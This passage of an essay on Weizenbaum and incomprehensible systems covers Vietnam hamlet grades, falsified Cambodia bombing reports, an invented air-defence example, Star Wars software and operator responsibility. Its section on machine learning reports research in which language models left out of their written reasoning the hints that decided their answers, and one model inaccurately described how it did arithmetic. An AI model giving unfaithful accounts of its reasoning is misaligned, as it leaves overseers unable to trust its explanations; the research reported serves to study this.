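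In the quarter after the grading, the share of months with bombing or artillery fire near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it. The average share was 28 percent. Dell and Querubin attribute the difference mainly to air strikes, because they find that the grade had little effect on ground troops. As a check, they looked at the 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to the planners. The difference did not appear that year.

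This is strong evidence that planners acted on the grade, since a difference in rounding alone raised the frequency of strikes by about a fifth of the average. It doesn't show that a computer selected the targets. Dell and Querubin note that planners with detailed intelligence about a valuable target would have bombed it whatever its grade. Their estimate therefore applies to places about which planners knew little else, where it makes sense that people would rely most on a number.

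Some of what Weizenbaum said fits this system well. The 1970 change was meant to make the grades more objective, but it made them harder to question, because the conditional probabilities were classified and the people who collected the answers did not know them. In 1967, a planner who doubted a grade could have asked the adviser who gave it for his reasons. From 1970, the adviser could repeat his answers but could not work out how they had led to a D.

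Weizenbaum's broader claims do not fit this system. He wrote that such systems follow rules "no one knows explicitly", but the designers had written these rules down, and Dell and Querubin could reproduce every rounded score more than forty years later. The St Andrews lecture illustrates incomprehensibility with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, because someone may know how it works and still not know the reason for a particular move. Someone with the Vietnam system's documents, however, can trace the reason for a particular hamlet's grade. Weizenbaum also thought the rules would be immune to change, but between 1970 and 1971 the system's managers altered the way the submodels combined, to give economic questions less weight. The planners depended on the grade largely because other people had decided to classify the probabilities and report a single grade, when they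 could have decided otherwise.

David Donovan, who watched the data collection during his tour of duty, complained in a memoir that overworked advisers hurried through the questions or left them to subordinates, and inflated the answers over time to show progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that inflation was widespread, because scores tended to fall during the period they studied. Gregory Daddis, another critic of the war's statistics, thinks the collectors made enough effort but their superiors relied too much on summary figures.

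A more serious problem would not have shown up in the program or the questionnaires. Dell and Querubin estimate that bombing made hamlets less secure. Going from no strikes to the average level raised the probability that a Viet Cong guerrilla squad was in the village by 27 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 38 percent. The next quarter's score then tended to fall, which made further bombing more likely. A planner who checked a low grade against later events would often have found guerrillas in the village and might have trusted the grades more. Following Lederberg's advice to validate programs by experience would have misled him unless he realised that the bombing had helped to bring the guerrillas there.

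Free-fire zones were another way to select targets, and commanders did not need a computer to use them. Troops in these zones could fire at anyone without violating the laws of war as the United States understood them. In a passage reproduced on ZNetwork, the historian Guenter Lewy describes "open zones" in about 1962, five years before the first hamlet grades, as areas that government forces could not enter and where artillery and aircraft bombarded villages at random. Dell and Querubin find no evidence that the military systematically used the hamlet grades to allocate anything except air strikes. The grades would have been a poor guide to the areas the Viet Cong held most firmly, because advisers collected no information on hamlets under Viet Cong control.

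The rules for attacking villages were also unlike an incomprehensible program, because anyone could read them and argue with them, as Weizenbaum had argued with his father's texts. Soldiers carried the rules on pocket cards. Crimes of War's *Free Fire Zones* recounts how the Pentagon added directives to the cards over time, including a ban on bombing a village without warning even if American troops had come under fire from it.

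In a survey of generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam, only 19 percent said the whole chain of command had followed the rules carefully before the My Lai massacre became public. A South Vietnamese official was supposed to approve some of the strikes on villages "whenever possible". The historian Nick Turse, whom Dell and Querubin cite, found that these officials often gave blanket permission for a whole region. Like the pilot in Weizenbaum's later example, they had given up the decision in advance, but they did so without a machine. Weizenbaum thought people had begun to give up judgment long before computers, and these officials are better evidence for that view than for his claims about software.

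### The Cambodia reports

The bombing of Cambodia became a public scandal after the essay was published and before the book was. American B-52s had secretly bombed the country in 1969 and 1970, although the United States recognised its neutrality. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* describes how the military hid the raids. The military briefed and launched each mission as a strike on a target in South Vietnam, then redirected the bombers in flight to a nearby target in Cambodia. Afterwards it destroyed the records of the actual strike and filed a report that gave the original target. A few selected officials learned the truth through private channels.

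An official who looked up one of these missions would have found a false location, whether he used a computer or a filing cabinet. The reports were falsified before they reached any machine, so the deception did not require altering a program or exploiting anyone's ignorance of programming. Understanding the Pentagon's computers would not have helped the official detect it. Cambodia is therefore weak evidence for Weizenbaum's claims about incomprehensible programs, though it does show how completely an official can depend on records he has no reason to suspect.

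He would have needed to talk to someone who knew where the aircraft had gone. The Senate Armed Services Committee did this at hearings from 16 July to 9 August 1973. General Earle Wheeler, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that secret tactical strikes in Cambodia stayed within 30 miles of the border. According to Time's *More Revelations on Bombing*, a witness named Moses told the committee that some had gone as far as 100 miles. A former sergeant, Thomas Marzullo, testified that the military had two teams on the ground in Laos in 1971 while the president was saying that no Americans were there.

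The false Cambodia reports had authors, unlike the Pentagon systems as Weizenbaum had described them. The senators tried to establish who had known about the false reports. The Pentagon acknowledged that President Nixon and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had authorised the raids. According to *This Day In History*, Laird and Henry Kissinger denied knowing about the falsified records.

The practice was also older than the B-52 raids. According to a caption in UPI's *The Nixon Presidency* (1973), Admiral Thomas Moorer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the committee about false reports of bombing in Indochina as far back as 1966. William Clements, the deputy defence secretary, said it was all a mistake. Like Kissinger in his remark about Watergate, he did not mention the people who did it.

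Officials who trusted the false reports have a better excuse than the planners who relied on hamlet grades, because the planners could have asked how the consultants had arrived at a grade, while the officials had no reason to question the reports. But the excuse applies only to people who did not know which country the B-52s were bombing. Laird said he knew nothing of the falsified records, but he had authorised the raids, so the records could not have misled him about where they took place.

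## How a computer system comes to hold knowledge that no one can check

Knowledge can get lost inside a program without anyone hiding it. The officers who falsified the Cambodia reports, by contrast, knew what they were hiding, and the consultants behind the hamlet scores could have explained their arithmetic to anyone with clearance. Weizenbaum gave a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* to programs in which knowledge had been lost this way, drawing on Wiener and on a passage by Marvin Minsky, a leader of AI research at MIT.

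Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT, reprints the Minsky passage. The passage describes a program that grows through fixes its programmer only partly understands. He loses track of the details and can no longer predict what the program will do, so he starts to rely on hope. Minsky expected this to get worse once several programmers worked on one program, each testing it on his own examples and adding his own advice. The program would become more effective, but none of them would understand all of it, and sometimes their changes would interact so badly that perhaps nobody could repair the damage. Minsky answered the common claim that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do by arguing that such a program has no single programmer.

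Judging by its title, Minsky's essay praised programming as a good medium for poorly understood ideas. Weizenbaum used the same description as a warning. Weizenbaum (1975) had already written that when programmers try to improve a program they built without a plan, each change makes other parts collapse, because the way the parts interact is "virtually fortuitous".

In 1972, Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's warning that people may understand a machine too late for their criticism to matter. Careful programming does not remove this delay in understanding.

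### Four sensible rules and an airliner

A few invented identification rules show how the process might go. An air force interviews its specialists, and a programmer writes down what they say:

- If a track is more than five minutes away from every filed flight plan, mark it "unplanned".
- If a track gives no usable reply to three radio challenges, mark it "silent".
- If a track is descending towards a defended base, mark it "approaching".
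- If a track is unplanned, silent and approaching, label it "hostile".

The specialists could defend each of these rules, but the program already contains less than they know. The air-traffic officer who suggested the first rule would have ignored it in bad weather, but nobody asked him about the weather and he didn't think to mention it.

A year later, crews complain that when two aircraft fly close together, their replies sometimes overlap, and the computer then assigns the friendly aircraft's code to the unknown one beside it. A second programmer makes the computer discard overlapping replies. She tests the change on recordings of the incidents, finds that it works, and moves to another job.

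Then a storm delays traffic into an airport near the base. An airliner arrives twelve minutes late and circles close to another aircraft. The wind has changed, so the controllers bring the airliner in over the base. Because it is late, the computer marks it "unplanned". Its replies overlap with the other aircraft's, so the computer discards them and marks it "silent". It is also "approaching", so the fourth rule labels it "hostile". Every rule has worked as its author intended, so a search for coding errors would find nothing.

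The fourth rule treats the three marks as separate pieces of evidence, when a single storm produced all of them. Suppose that on an ordinary day 1 airliner in 20 is unplanned, 1 in 50 is silent and 1 in 10 is approaching. If these things happen independently, the chance of all three is

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

In a storm the figures might be 1 in 2, 1 in 5 and 1 in 2, which multiply to 1 in 20. If 200 airliners arrived in such weather over a season, the program would label about ten of them hostile.

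Anyone who sees the four rules and the patch together can work this out. But 1,000 rules can form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three, almost none of which will ever cause trouble. The air-traffic officer and the second programmer are the most likely to recognise the dangerous combinations, but they have never met.

Connecting systems hides the reasoning further. Suppose the centre sends its labels to a missile unit but leaves out the three marks to save capacity. The unit displays "hostile" and reports the track back under its own number. If the centre's computer counts this as an independent report, the identification officer sees two sources for a judgment that rests on one set of rules.

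He can ask for an explanation, and a well-designed program would list the three marks, all accurate as the rules define them. He would still not know that the computer had received replies from this aircraft and discarded them.

### Rosenberg's definition, and why she thought it led to trust

Rosenberg thought that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on what a person is trying to do with it and on the standard he applies. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffle the analysts who have to modify it. By this definition, the label in the example is clear to an officer who wants to know what "hostile" means, but incomprehensible when he wants to know whether to believe it about this aircraft.

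Rosenberg's definition also covers the people who design, maintain and use a system, whereas Butler Lampson, a researcher at Xerox, had said that the source text completely defines it. Rosenberg included people partly because even a perfectly readable program may solve a different problem from the one its users think it solves. She called such systems "functionally incomprehensible".

She did not think that size alone made a system incomprehensible. Her example was MACSYMA, a very large calculus program that users could check against the mathematics. Weizenbaum had said the same of Mathlab. An identification officer has no such theory of hostile aircraft to check a program against, and both he and the program rely on rules of thumb.

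She traces the causes to a stage before anyone writes code. In the late 1960s, the designers of a computer system for the Bank of America found that no set of rules fully described what the bank did. Its staff had settled unusual cases informally, client by client. The bank had to invent rules to computerise the work, and this discouraged the staff from making personal decisions. The air-traffic officer's unspoken exception for bad weather would disappear in much the same way.

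The later causes are more mundane. Programmers work to deadlines and skimp on testing and documentation. A patch is quicker than a redesign, and Rosenberg adds that restructuring a program is dull work after the fun of hunting down a bug. Managers divide large projects into such small tasks that many coders never learn what their piece is for. By the time users report faults, the designers have usually moved on to other projects.

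The users must then either redo the computer's work themselves or accept its output. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, thought simple economics settled the matter, since nobody can afford to pay a person for a week's work that a computer does in five minutes. Rosenberg replied that unjustified dependence on the output is unacceptable in military command and control. She also quotes Admiral Moorer, who as chairman of the Joint Chiefs regretted that "we have become slaves to these damned computers". She takes this as proof that officials' sense of control was an illusion. But Moorer had also told the Senate about years of false bombing reports, so he may simply have wanted something to blame.

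In the abstract of her thesis, Rosenberg claims a "strong relationship" between incomprehensibility and the need to trust, but she measures neither. Her evidence is other people's writing and her conversations with computer scientists, many of whom had a favourite incomprehensible system, often an operating system. But her argument needs little evidence when applied to an operator who has no time. If he can neither repeat nor inspect the calculation, and has no other source, he can only accept the output or ignore it. It is less clear that his trust must be unjustified. Rosenberg moves rather quickly from reliance without understanding to "faith", although a long record of correct outputs is also a reason for confidence.

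### Losing the ability to do without the computer

Even with enough time, staff may be unable to repeat the computer's work. Rosenberg observed that a workplace organised around a computer soon cannot function without it, and eventually the staff may forget how. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that operators of automated plants lose their manual skill because they rarely practise it, yet designers expect them to take over when the automation fails, which is often when the task is hardest.

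Some recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied specialists who had each done thousands of examinations, at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without the software, the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent before the software arrived to 22.4 percent in the months afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not an experiment, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

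An identification officer might lose skill faster than a doctor, who at least sees the bowel for himself. An officer who has accepted the computer's labels for years may never have had to tell a late airliner from a bomber by its movements, and he rarely finds out which of his past judgments were wrong.

### Strategic Computing and the missile shield

In the 1980s, the American military planned to rely on stored rules in much faster and more dangerous situations. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky introduces articles he wrote at the time about two such programmes. One was Strategic Computing, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had sponsored much of the early computer science research in America. It included the pilot's associate that worried Weizenbaum, a driverless army vehicle, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The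 associate and the naval system both relied on expert systems, so they depended on specialists being able to say what they knew.

The other programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a proposed shield that would use weapons in space to stop nuclear missiles. Its software would have had to distinguish warheads from decoys and assign weapons to the warheads within minutes. In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who had long worked with the Naval Research Laboratory, resigned from a panel advising on the software and published his reasons.

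Parnas argued that nobody could specify the program properly, because nobody knew what an attack would look like. Nobody could test the finished system under realistic conditions short of a nuclear war, either. Large programs usually become reliable only after people have used them and corrected the faults they found, but the first real use of this one would be over before anyone could correct anything. Testing also gives less assurance about software than about most other engineering, because a program that handles 300 targets correctly may fail on 299 if they arrive in an order that exposes a fault, whereas a bridge that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine.

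Parnas was especially scornful of expert systems. He wrote that the rules drawn from studying specialists tend to be incomplete and inconsistent, and that programmers add a new rule whenever the old ones fail, until nobody can predict what the program will do. This resembles Minsky's 1967 description, but Parnas offered it as a reason not to build such systems.

His best-known opponents were the Eastport group, a panel led by the computer scientist Danny Cohen that reported to the programme at the end of 1985. They agreed that one huge, centrally controlled program would be a mistake. They proposed many loosely connected battle groups, each able to fight without the others, so that engineers could test one group and infer how the whole would perform. Other defenders pointed to the American telephone network, an enormous system that worked very well although nobody had tested all of it in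 advance.

That autumn at MIT, Parnas and Weizenbaum debated Cohen and Charles Seitz, another member of the group. Jacky attended and reported on the debate for a newsletter. He had also written what he believes was the first popular article to explain that software would be a serious problem for the shield.

The Eastport design answers part of the objection. Fewer connections mean fewer unforeseen interactions, as the arithmetic of pairs and triples suggests. But if every battle group runs the same program, a decoy that fools one will probably fool them all, just as one storm set off three rules. The telephone comparison is weaker still, because telephone engineers had millions of calls a day to learn from and the callers were not trying to defeat the network. Parnas claimed that nobody would ever have good grounds to trust the software, so he did not have to show that it would fail. The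 United States never built the shield, so no test has contradicted him.

### When there is no rule to read

Weizenbaum worried that programmers without any theory might produce intelligent programs. In his 1976 comments on Weizenbaum's book, Kuipers called this "exceedingly unlikely", because the problems were too hard to solve without deep theory. That was a reasonable view at the time, but machine learning has since made a lot of progress without such a theory. Programs now recognise objects in photographs and hold conversations, and nobody can give a full theory of how they do it.

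A programmer who trains such a model does not write rules for the task. She starts with a formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a collection of examples, perhaps radar tracks that people have labelled. For each batch of examples the computer measures the error and changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in weight)

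After enough repetitions, the model labels most of the examples correctly. Anyone with access can read every weight, but no single weight corresponds to a statement such as "a late aircraft is suspicious". If all the airliners in the examples flew in good weather, the model may treat the way aircraft fly in bad weather as a sign of hostility, and reading the code would not reveal the mistake.

*The Limits of Computation* draws on ELIZA and Weizenbaum's book to understand products such as ChatGPT. Weizenbaum's complaint needs some adjustment to fit these products. He objected to programs patched together by so many authors that in effect they had none. Developers of a learned model can usually explain how they trained it, but they cannot state the rule that the training produced.

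Explanation methods are meant to give the user some account of how a program reached its output. For image classifiers, a common method colours the parts of the picture that most affected the output. Such a map can expose an obvious mistake, such as labelling a vehicle a tank because of the mud around it. But Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained models with random numbers and found that some methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps mostly traced the edges in the picture, but a user would still have found them convincing.

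A language model can give reasons in plain English, which sounds like what Buchanan wanted from programs in 1976. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether those reasons were the real ones by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. In cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Later models may do better, and planted hints are an artificial test. But an operator reading the explanations that omitted the hint could not have told that they left out what had decided the answer.

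Researchers can sometimes find out more by examining the model's internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model incorrectly described carrying the one, as taught in school. The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it succeeded, specialists took far longer to explain an answer than the model took to produce it, which is the delay Wiener described in 1960.

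None of these methods is meant to show that an output is true. Even if an officer knew exactly why a model labelled a track hostile, he would still have to judge whether those reasons were sound for that aircraft, and he may no longer have the skill to do so.

### How far testing can replace understanding

However, people safely rely on many things that they do not understand, and sometimes that nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. If a system has a long record of being right, an operator can have good reason to accept its output even though he cannot assess it himself. This combination is *knowledge dependence*, and it is not irrational. Lederberg had made a similar case to Weizenbaum when he proposed to validate programs by experience.

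Testers can roughly estimate how much of that experience they need. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it mislabels fewer than one airliner in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 airliners without an error. Air-defence testers could collect that many from ordinary traffic. However, the calculation assumes that the trials resemble the cases in which people will use the system. Fair-weather trials of the invented rules would give an error rate of about 1 in 10,000, which is correct for fair weather, but would not reveal the rate of 1 in 20 in storms.

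War tends to break this assumption. Airliners change their routes, radios fail, and friendly aircraft come home damaged and off course. Above all, the enemy can look for ways to make the system wrong. The trials of Igloo White's sensors used real trucks, not tape recordings of trucks, and no number of extra trials with real trucks would have helped. Armies also modify their software in a hurry during a war, so the version in use may no longer be the one that passed the tests. If nobody visits the target afterwards, errors are not recorded, and a bad system can gain a good reputation.

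This doesn't affect every output equally. A computer that works out where an interceptor can meet a target relies on physics that stays the same in wartime, so a crew has little reason to doubt the result as long as the track is correct. Identification is affected more because it depends on how people behave, and some of those people are trying to deceive the system.

An operator can therefore know that a system did well in testing and still not know whether today's conditions are like the tests. Weizenbaum wanted computer scientists to warn people about limits, and such warnings would help here. An officer who knew that the "hostile" label was unreliable in storms would need only a weather report to tell whether to doubt it. But someone has to discover a limit before anyone can pass it on, and the testers had no reason to look for this one because they saw good results in fair weather.

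## Whether a dependent operator is still autonomous and responsible

An officer may know that his system did well in testing but have only minutes to decide whether to fire on an aircraft it labels hostile. If he fires and the aircraft is an airliner, he kills its passengers because of a label he had no way to check. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued in a 1998 chapter on information technology in public office that people in this position lose their autonomy, and with it their moral responsibility for what happens. Rooksby set out his argument in *How to be a responsible slave* (2009) and rejected most of it. Her objections are good, but they are more convincing for police officers and office workers than for the crew of a missile battery.

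### Good reasons without evidence

Van den Hoven took his starting point from Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, who had noticed how many things he believed without having any evidence for them, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He believed them because he had reason to think that somebody else had the evidence. Hardwig put the relation between a layman B and an expert A into a formula, where *p* is any claim that evidence could support:

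B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that *p*.

B then depends on A for his knowledge of *p*. B's reasons for believing *p* are facts about A, such as A's training and work on the question, and Hardwig insists that they are not evidence for *p*. The case that smoking causes cancer gets no stronger when one more layman learns that doctors have studied it. In the same way, thirty people in a direction centre may accept the label "hostile" without adding to the evidence the computer already had.

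Hardwig nevertheless thought that B was rational to believe *p*, even if he could not follow A's reasoning or judge its quality. Otherwise much of what people believe in a complicated society would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the society learned more. He also thought that a layman "cannot rationally refuse to defer" to an expert, because doing so replaces a better informed opinion with a less informed one. A patient who asks his family doctor about the cardiologist is still not independent, since he now depends on both of them.

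Hardwig was writing about human experts, and he said that a chain of such appeals must end with someone who has the evidence. With a computer, it is hard to say who that is. Nobody at the direction centre has worked out that this particular aircraft is hostile. The people who tested the system have evidence only about how often its labels were right in the tests. Those results can give the officer good reasons to rely on the label, but he is in a weaker position than the patient, whose cardiologist has examined him.

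### Four features of an epistemic niche

Most people who depend on experts can take some time over it. A patient can ask for a second opinion or put off the operation. Van den Hoven was interested in workplaces where nobody can do this, which he called *epistemic niches*. In Rooksby's summary a niche has four features, and all of them can fit an identification officer in air defence:

- *The user cannot inspect the system.* He may have no access to what the computers are doing, or there may be too much of it to follow. The officer sees a track and a label. He does not see the radio replies that the program threw away.
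- *The user is under pressure.* He has very little time, he must decide, and he cannot get expert help from outside. If a bomber may be ten minutes from Boston, the officer can't ring the programmer, and waiting is also a decision.
- *The system may be wrong.* Its designers may have misunderstood the world, or it may fail abruptly in unfamiliar conditions. It may contain bugs, the testers may have missed something, and connected systems may affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw. The invented identification program went wrong in a storm without a single bug.
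- *The system is opaque.* Because of the other three features, the user cannot do what people normally do to find out whether an expert is reliable, such as questioning him or hearing other experts argue with him.

Rooksby points out that opacity follows from the other conditions, so it is not really a separate one. The pressure condition matters most because it can change from one hour to the next. A SAGE officer was not in a niche as long as he had time to telephone another installation, but he might be in one an hour later if he no longer had time to call.

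Van den Hoven calls a user *epistemically enslaved* to a system if he depends on it for knowledge and works inside a niche of which the system is part. The argument from there to lost responsibility has four steps:

1. The officer accepts that the aircraft is hostile, but he does not know the grounds on which this is true. He therefore lacks intellectual autonomy.
2. Without intellectual autonomy, he cannot decide for himself what to do, and he cannot fully justify his actions to other people.
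3. Deciding for oneself and being able to account for one's actions are part of what moral autonomy is, so he lacks moral autonomy too.
4. A person who lacks moral autonomy is not morally responsible for a disaster that results from his use of the system.

Van den Hoven argued that the user loses intellectual autonomy because people cannot simply choose what to believe. In his account, training has taught the user to treat the system's picture of the world as accurate, so when the label "hostile" appears, the user has no choice but to believe it.

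In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven himself says more cautiously that computer users *may* come to depend on their tools in a way that stops them from thinking for themselves about what is right and accounting to others for what they did. Their "cognitive reach" may then exceed their "moral grasp". This warning about what can happen to people at work is easier to defend than the claim that it always happens in a niche.

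The step from intellectual autonomy to justification looks doubtful even without Rooksby's objections. An officer who fired because of a false label can defend himself by saying that the system was rarely wrong, that he had two minutes, and that a city was at stake. Other people can examine each of these reasons, and by Hardwig's standard they may be good ones. But he cannot give any evidence about the aircraft. Whether he can still "fully" justify what he did depends on how strictly one reads "fully".

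### Mechanics, power tools and glasses

Rooksby objects that epistemic enslavement is common. People can rarely cross-examine the experts they rely on, and experts make mistakes that others cannot detect. Almost any dependence on an expert therefore has the features of a niche except time pressure. By van den Hoven's definition, she says, she would be enslaved to her mechanic, to the makers of her power tools and even to her glasses. If such enslavement took away responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than we ordinarily assume.

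An article by van den Hoven (1999) rather supports her. He applied a similar worry to scientists who use the World Wide Web, where doubts about the reliability of information might compromise their capacity to take full moral responsibility. A worry that broad would apply to almost every job.

But ordinary judgments may not go against van den Hoven as clearly as Rooksby thinks. Suppose a driver collects her car from a competent garage, the brakes fail at the next crossing, and she hits a pedestrian. She relied on the mechanic and had no time to do anything else. Most people would excuse her because she had every reason to think the brakes worked, not because she had lost her autonomy.

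An officer who fires because of a false label may have this same excuse of ignorance. It would excuse him, as van den Hoven's argument was meant to, without relying on that argument's doubtful steps about autonomy. But ignorance may not excuse someone who had warning signs. If the driver had heard the brakes grinding on the way to the crossing, people would ask why she had not stopped.

Van den Hoven also worried that responsibility might disappear altogether, because the "expert" in these cases is a computer, which cannot bear responsibility. Rooksby answers, and it seems right, that this can happen with any equipment, since a tool sometimes breaks when neither its designer nor its builder is at fault.

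### Accepting an output without believing it

Rooksby also denies that anyone has to believe a computer. She agrees that people cannot choose their beliefs at will, but argues that this does not mean a computer's output compels belief, any more than a petrol gauge does. She borrows the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between *believing* a claim, which is having a strong sense that it is true, and *accepting* it, which is deciding to use it as a premise in reasoning and acting, whatever one feels about it. For example, an air traffic controller may see an aircraft heading for a runway that her system reports as clear. She may believe her eyes but still accept the report and act as if the runway were empty, because the system is right far more often than she is.

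People do sometimes accept a computer's output without believing it. *Computer Says No* (Weggemans, 2025), a Leiden doctoral thesis about the authority of digital technology, gives the example of a tourist who followed his navigation app into a motorway tunnel in Amsterdam on a bicycle. He told a television reporter that he had seen red signs and thought he was not allowed in, but the app showed a bicycle lane. He blamed the app, and a police officer replied that he also had brains. Weggemans uses cases like this to argue that trust cannot fully explain why people obey computers, since some of them obey outputs they think are wrong, though this one case doesn't prove much.

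Because of this distinction, the operator can argue that it was reasonable to defer to the computer, but not that the computer forced him to believe the aircraft was hostile. Other people can then ask about the computer's record and what else he knew at the time. He can answer for accepting the label because accepting it was something he did.

For many military operators, though, this makes little practical difference. Rooksby's controller can look out of a window, but the identification officer has only a display and perhaps a feeling that the track looks like a late airliner. If he fires on an aircraft he privately takes for an airliner, he is not obviously in a better moral position than a colleague who sincerely believed the label. He has kept his intellectual autonomy but acted against his own judgment. Rooksby says she has no space to discuss when people should trust their own judgment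 over an expert's, which is what the officer most needs to know.

### The French police

The objection that does most damage to van den Hoven uses one of his own examples. French police officers shot and killed the driver of a car that they believed to be stolen, because a computer had given them false information. Rooksby is willing to grant that the officers were epistemically enslaved as to whether the car was stolen. But the computer had not recommended any course of action, and there are other ways to deal with a stolen car than to shoot the driver. (She assumes that these were open to the officers, and does not go into what happened on the road.)

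Rooksby treats enslavement as a plea of ignorance and tests it with a rule from the philosopher Ronald Milo. Ignorance excuses a person only if he could not have avoided the act, given what he did not know, and nobody could reasonably have expected him to know better. This rule does not excuse the officers, because people who wrongly believe that a car is stolen can still avoid killing the driver. They are therefore answerable for the shooting, even if they are not responsible for the false belief. Rooksby leaves open whether they also deserve blame.

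A simple way to apply this is to ask whether the act would have been right if the output had been true. Shooting the driver would presumably have been wrong even if he had stolen the car, so the false record cannot excuse it. Much the same reasoning applies to the planners who used low hamlet grades to choose bombing targets in Vietnam, because even an accurate D meant only that security was poor in a place where civilians lived.

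Air defence is different because shooting down the aircraft is right if it really is a bomber on its way to a city. The officer's decision is wrong only because the label was false, and he could not check it. He may still have some discretion, for example if he has time to send a fighter to look at the aircraft before anyone launches a missile. But when he has no such time, Rooksby's point about the police does not show that he could have avoided the disaster.

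### When the output is an instruction to fire

Suppose the officer's display shows the order "engage" instead of the label "hostile". Rooksby concedes in a parenthesis that people who receive orders from a system may have no real choice, because they have no reasonable alternative to obeying, and this is a large concession for military purposes.

It does not affect her claim that dependence is common, but that claim does not help anyone decide about this case. Her point about belief also still holds, since an operator can press the button without believing that he should. This shows that he can still think for himself, but it doesn't give him an alternative action. The argument from discretion is weakened most, because an instruction to fire removes the gap that existed in the police case between the information that the car was stolen and the decision to shoot.

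How much moral autonomy an operator keeps depends partly on the interface. The recommendation "engage" combines a claim about the aircraft with a judgment about what to do about it. If the display shows both, for instance "hostile, eight minutes from the city, engage", the operator can still ask himself whether anyone should fire at such an aircraft. He needs no knowledge of the program to answer, and he would notice if the computer recommended a missile against an intruder that had already turned for home. If the display shows only "engage", he can't make this judgment because he lacks the facts it depends on. Designers can therefore leave an operator some moral autonomy, even when he can't check the facts, by displaying them separately from the advice.

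The operator's responsibility also depends on whether "engage" is an order. A computer has no authority of its own, so the word becomes an order only when commanders tell crews to obey it, or when crews know that they will have to explain themselves only if they depart from it. The operator can always refuse to press the button, but it may be unreasonable to expect him to. If nothing seems wrong, and thousands of people will die if the output is right and he ignores it, it is hard to say that he should have refused. But he should refuse if he can see on a camera that the target is a ferry full of passengers, and not understanding the program would not excuse him for firing.

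When a computer takes over an operator's decisions, the discretion usually passes to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this change in public offices that issue student loans, benefits and speeding tickets. Officials there used to decide how a rule applied to each person. Programs now apply the same rules to everyone, and the managers and computer experts who turn policies into programs have the discretion instead. A missile crew that has to obey an "engage" command is in a similar position to those officials. The people who wrote the firing rule had far longer to think about it than the crew will have.

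### Responsibility for the conditions of work

Van den Hoven did not want operators to escape responsibility so easily, so he proposed looking at what they had done earlier. He followed the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who separates the duty to see that a task gets done from the duty to see that nobody is harmed in the process. Van den Hoven added a *meta-task responsibility*, the duty to see that conditions make it possible to fulfil both. He thought that anyone who takes on a task also takes on this responsibility. On this view, epistemic enslavement is at best a partial excuse, because even an operator who was helpless during the two minutes he had to decide could have acted in the months before.

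A driver who falls asleep cannot control the car, but he is responsible for having set off exhausted. Similarly, meta-task responsibility for an identification officer might mean asking before his first shift how the "hostile" label performs in storms, or reporting a broken telephone line. The pilot in Weizenbaum's example, who tells his aircraft to destroy every tank column without asking him, has plainly neglected this responsibility.

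Rooksby accepts part of this. She imagines a man who has to feed his dog and plans to take the bus to the butcher's every Saturday. He should make sure he has Saturdays free and knows which bus to catch. She calls these duties *internal*, because they concern his own capacities. His *external* duties concern other people and outside conditions, such as whether the butcher will have any chicken livers. She thinks even a man acting alone should only have to take reasonable steps to meet his external duties.

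If every employee in an organisation had to check the computers, her colleagues, her superiors and everyone on whom those people relied, the duties would quickly become unmanageable. Rooksby argues that such duties belong to the group as a whole, which can assign them to supervisors or hire an outside assessor. If the group does this properly, its other members do not need to repeat the checks.

She gives two practical reasons for not placing external duties on every employee. The first, which she calls the Demandingness Problem, is that most users cannot find the faults in an information system. They may notice that the system misrepresents the world, but they are unlikely to find a bug or an unforeseen interaction, and even the designers cannot guarantee that there are none. A user who hires an expert to look for faults will depend on that expert.

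Her other reason, the Source of the Error Problem, is political. An information system's output contains both what people enter and what its programs compute, and the user often cannot tell which is which. A junior employee with a duty to check that her information is accurate might therefore have to find out whether her superiors are lying. For example, a Pentagon clerk who took this duty seriously would have had to uncover the secret bombing of Cambodia.

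Rooksby is right that it would be unfair to put all this on the operator. But she admits that her alternative may leave "no obvious candidate to hold answerable for a disaster". She calls this a different sort of problem, though it is the same problem for someone who wants to know who should answer for a destroyed airliner. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three of their deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. The two researchers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any one person.

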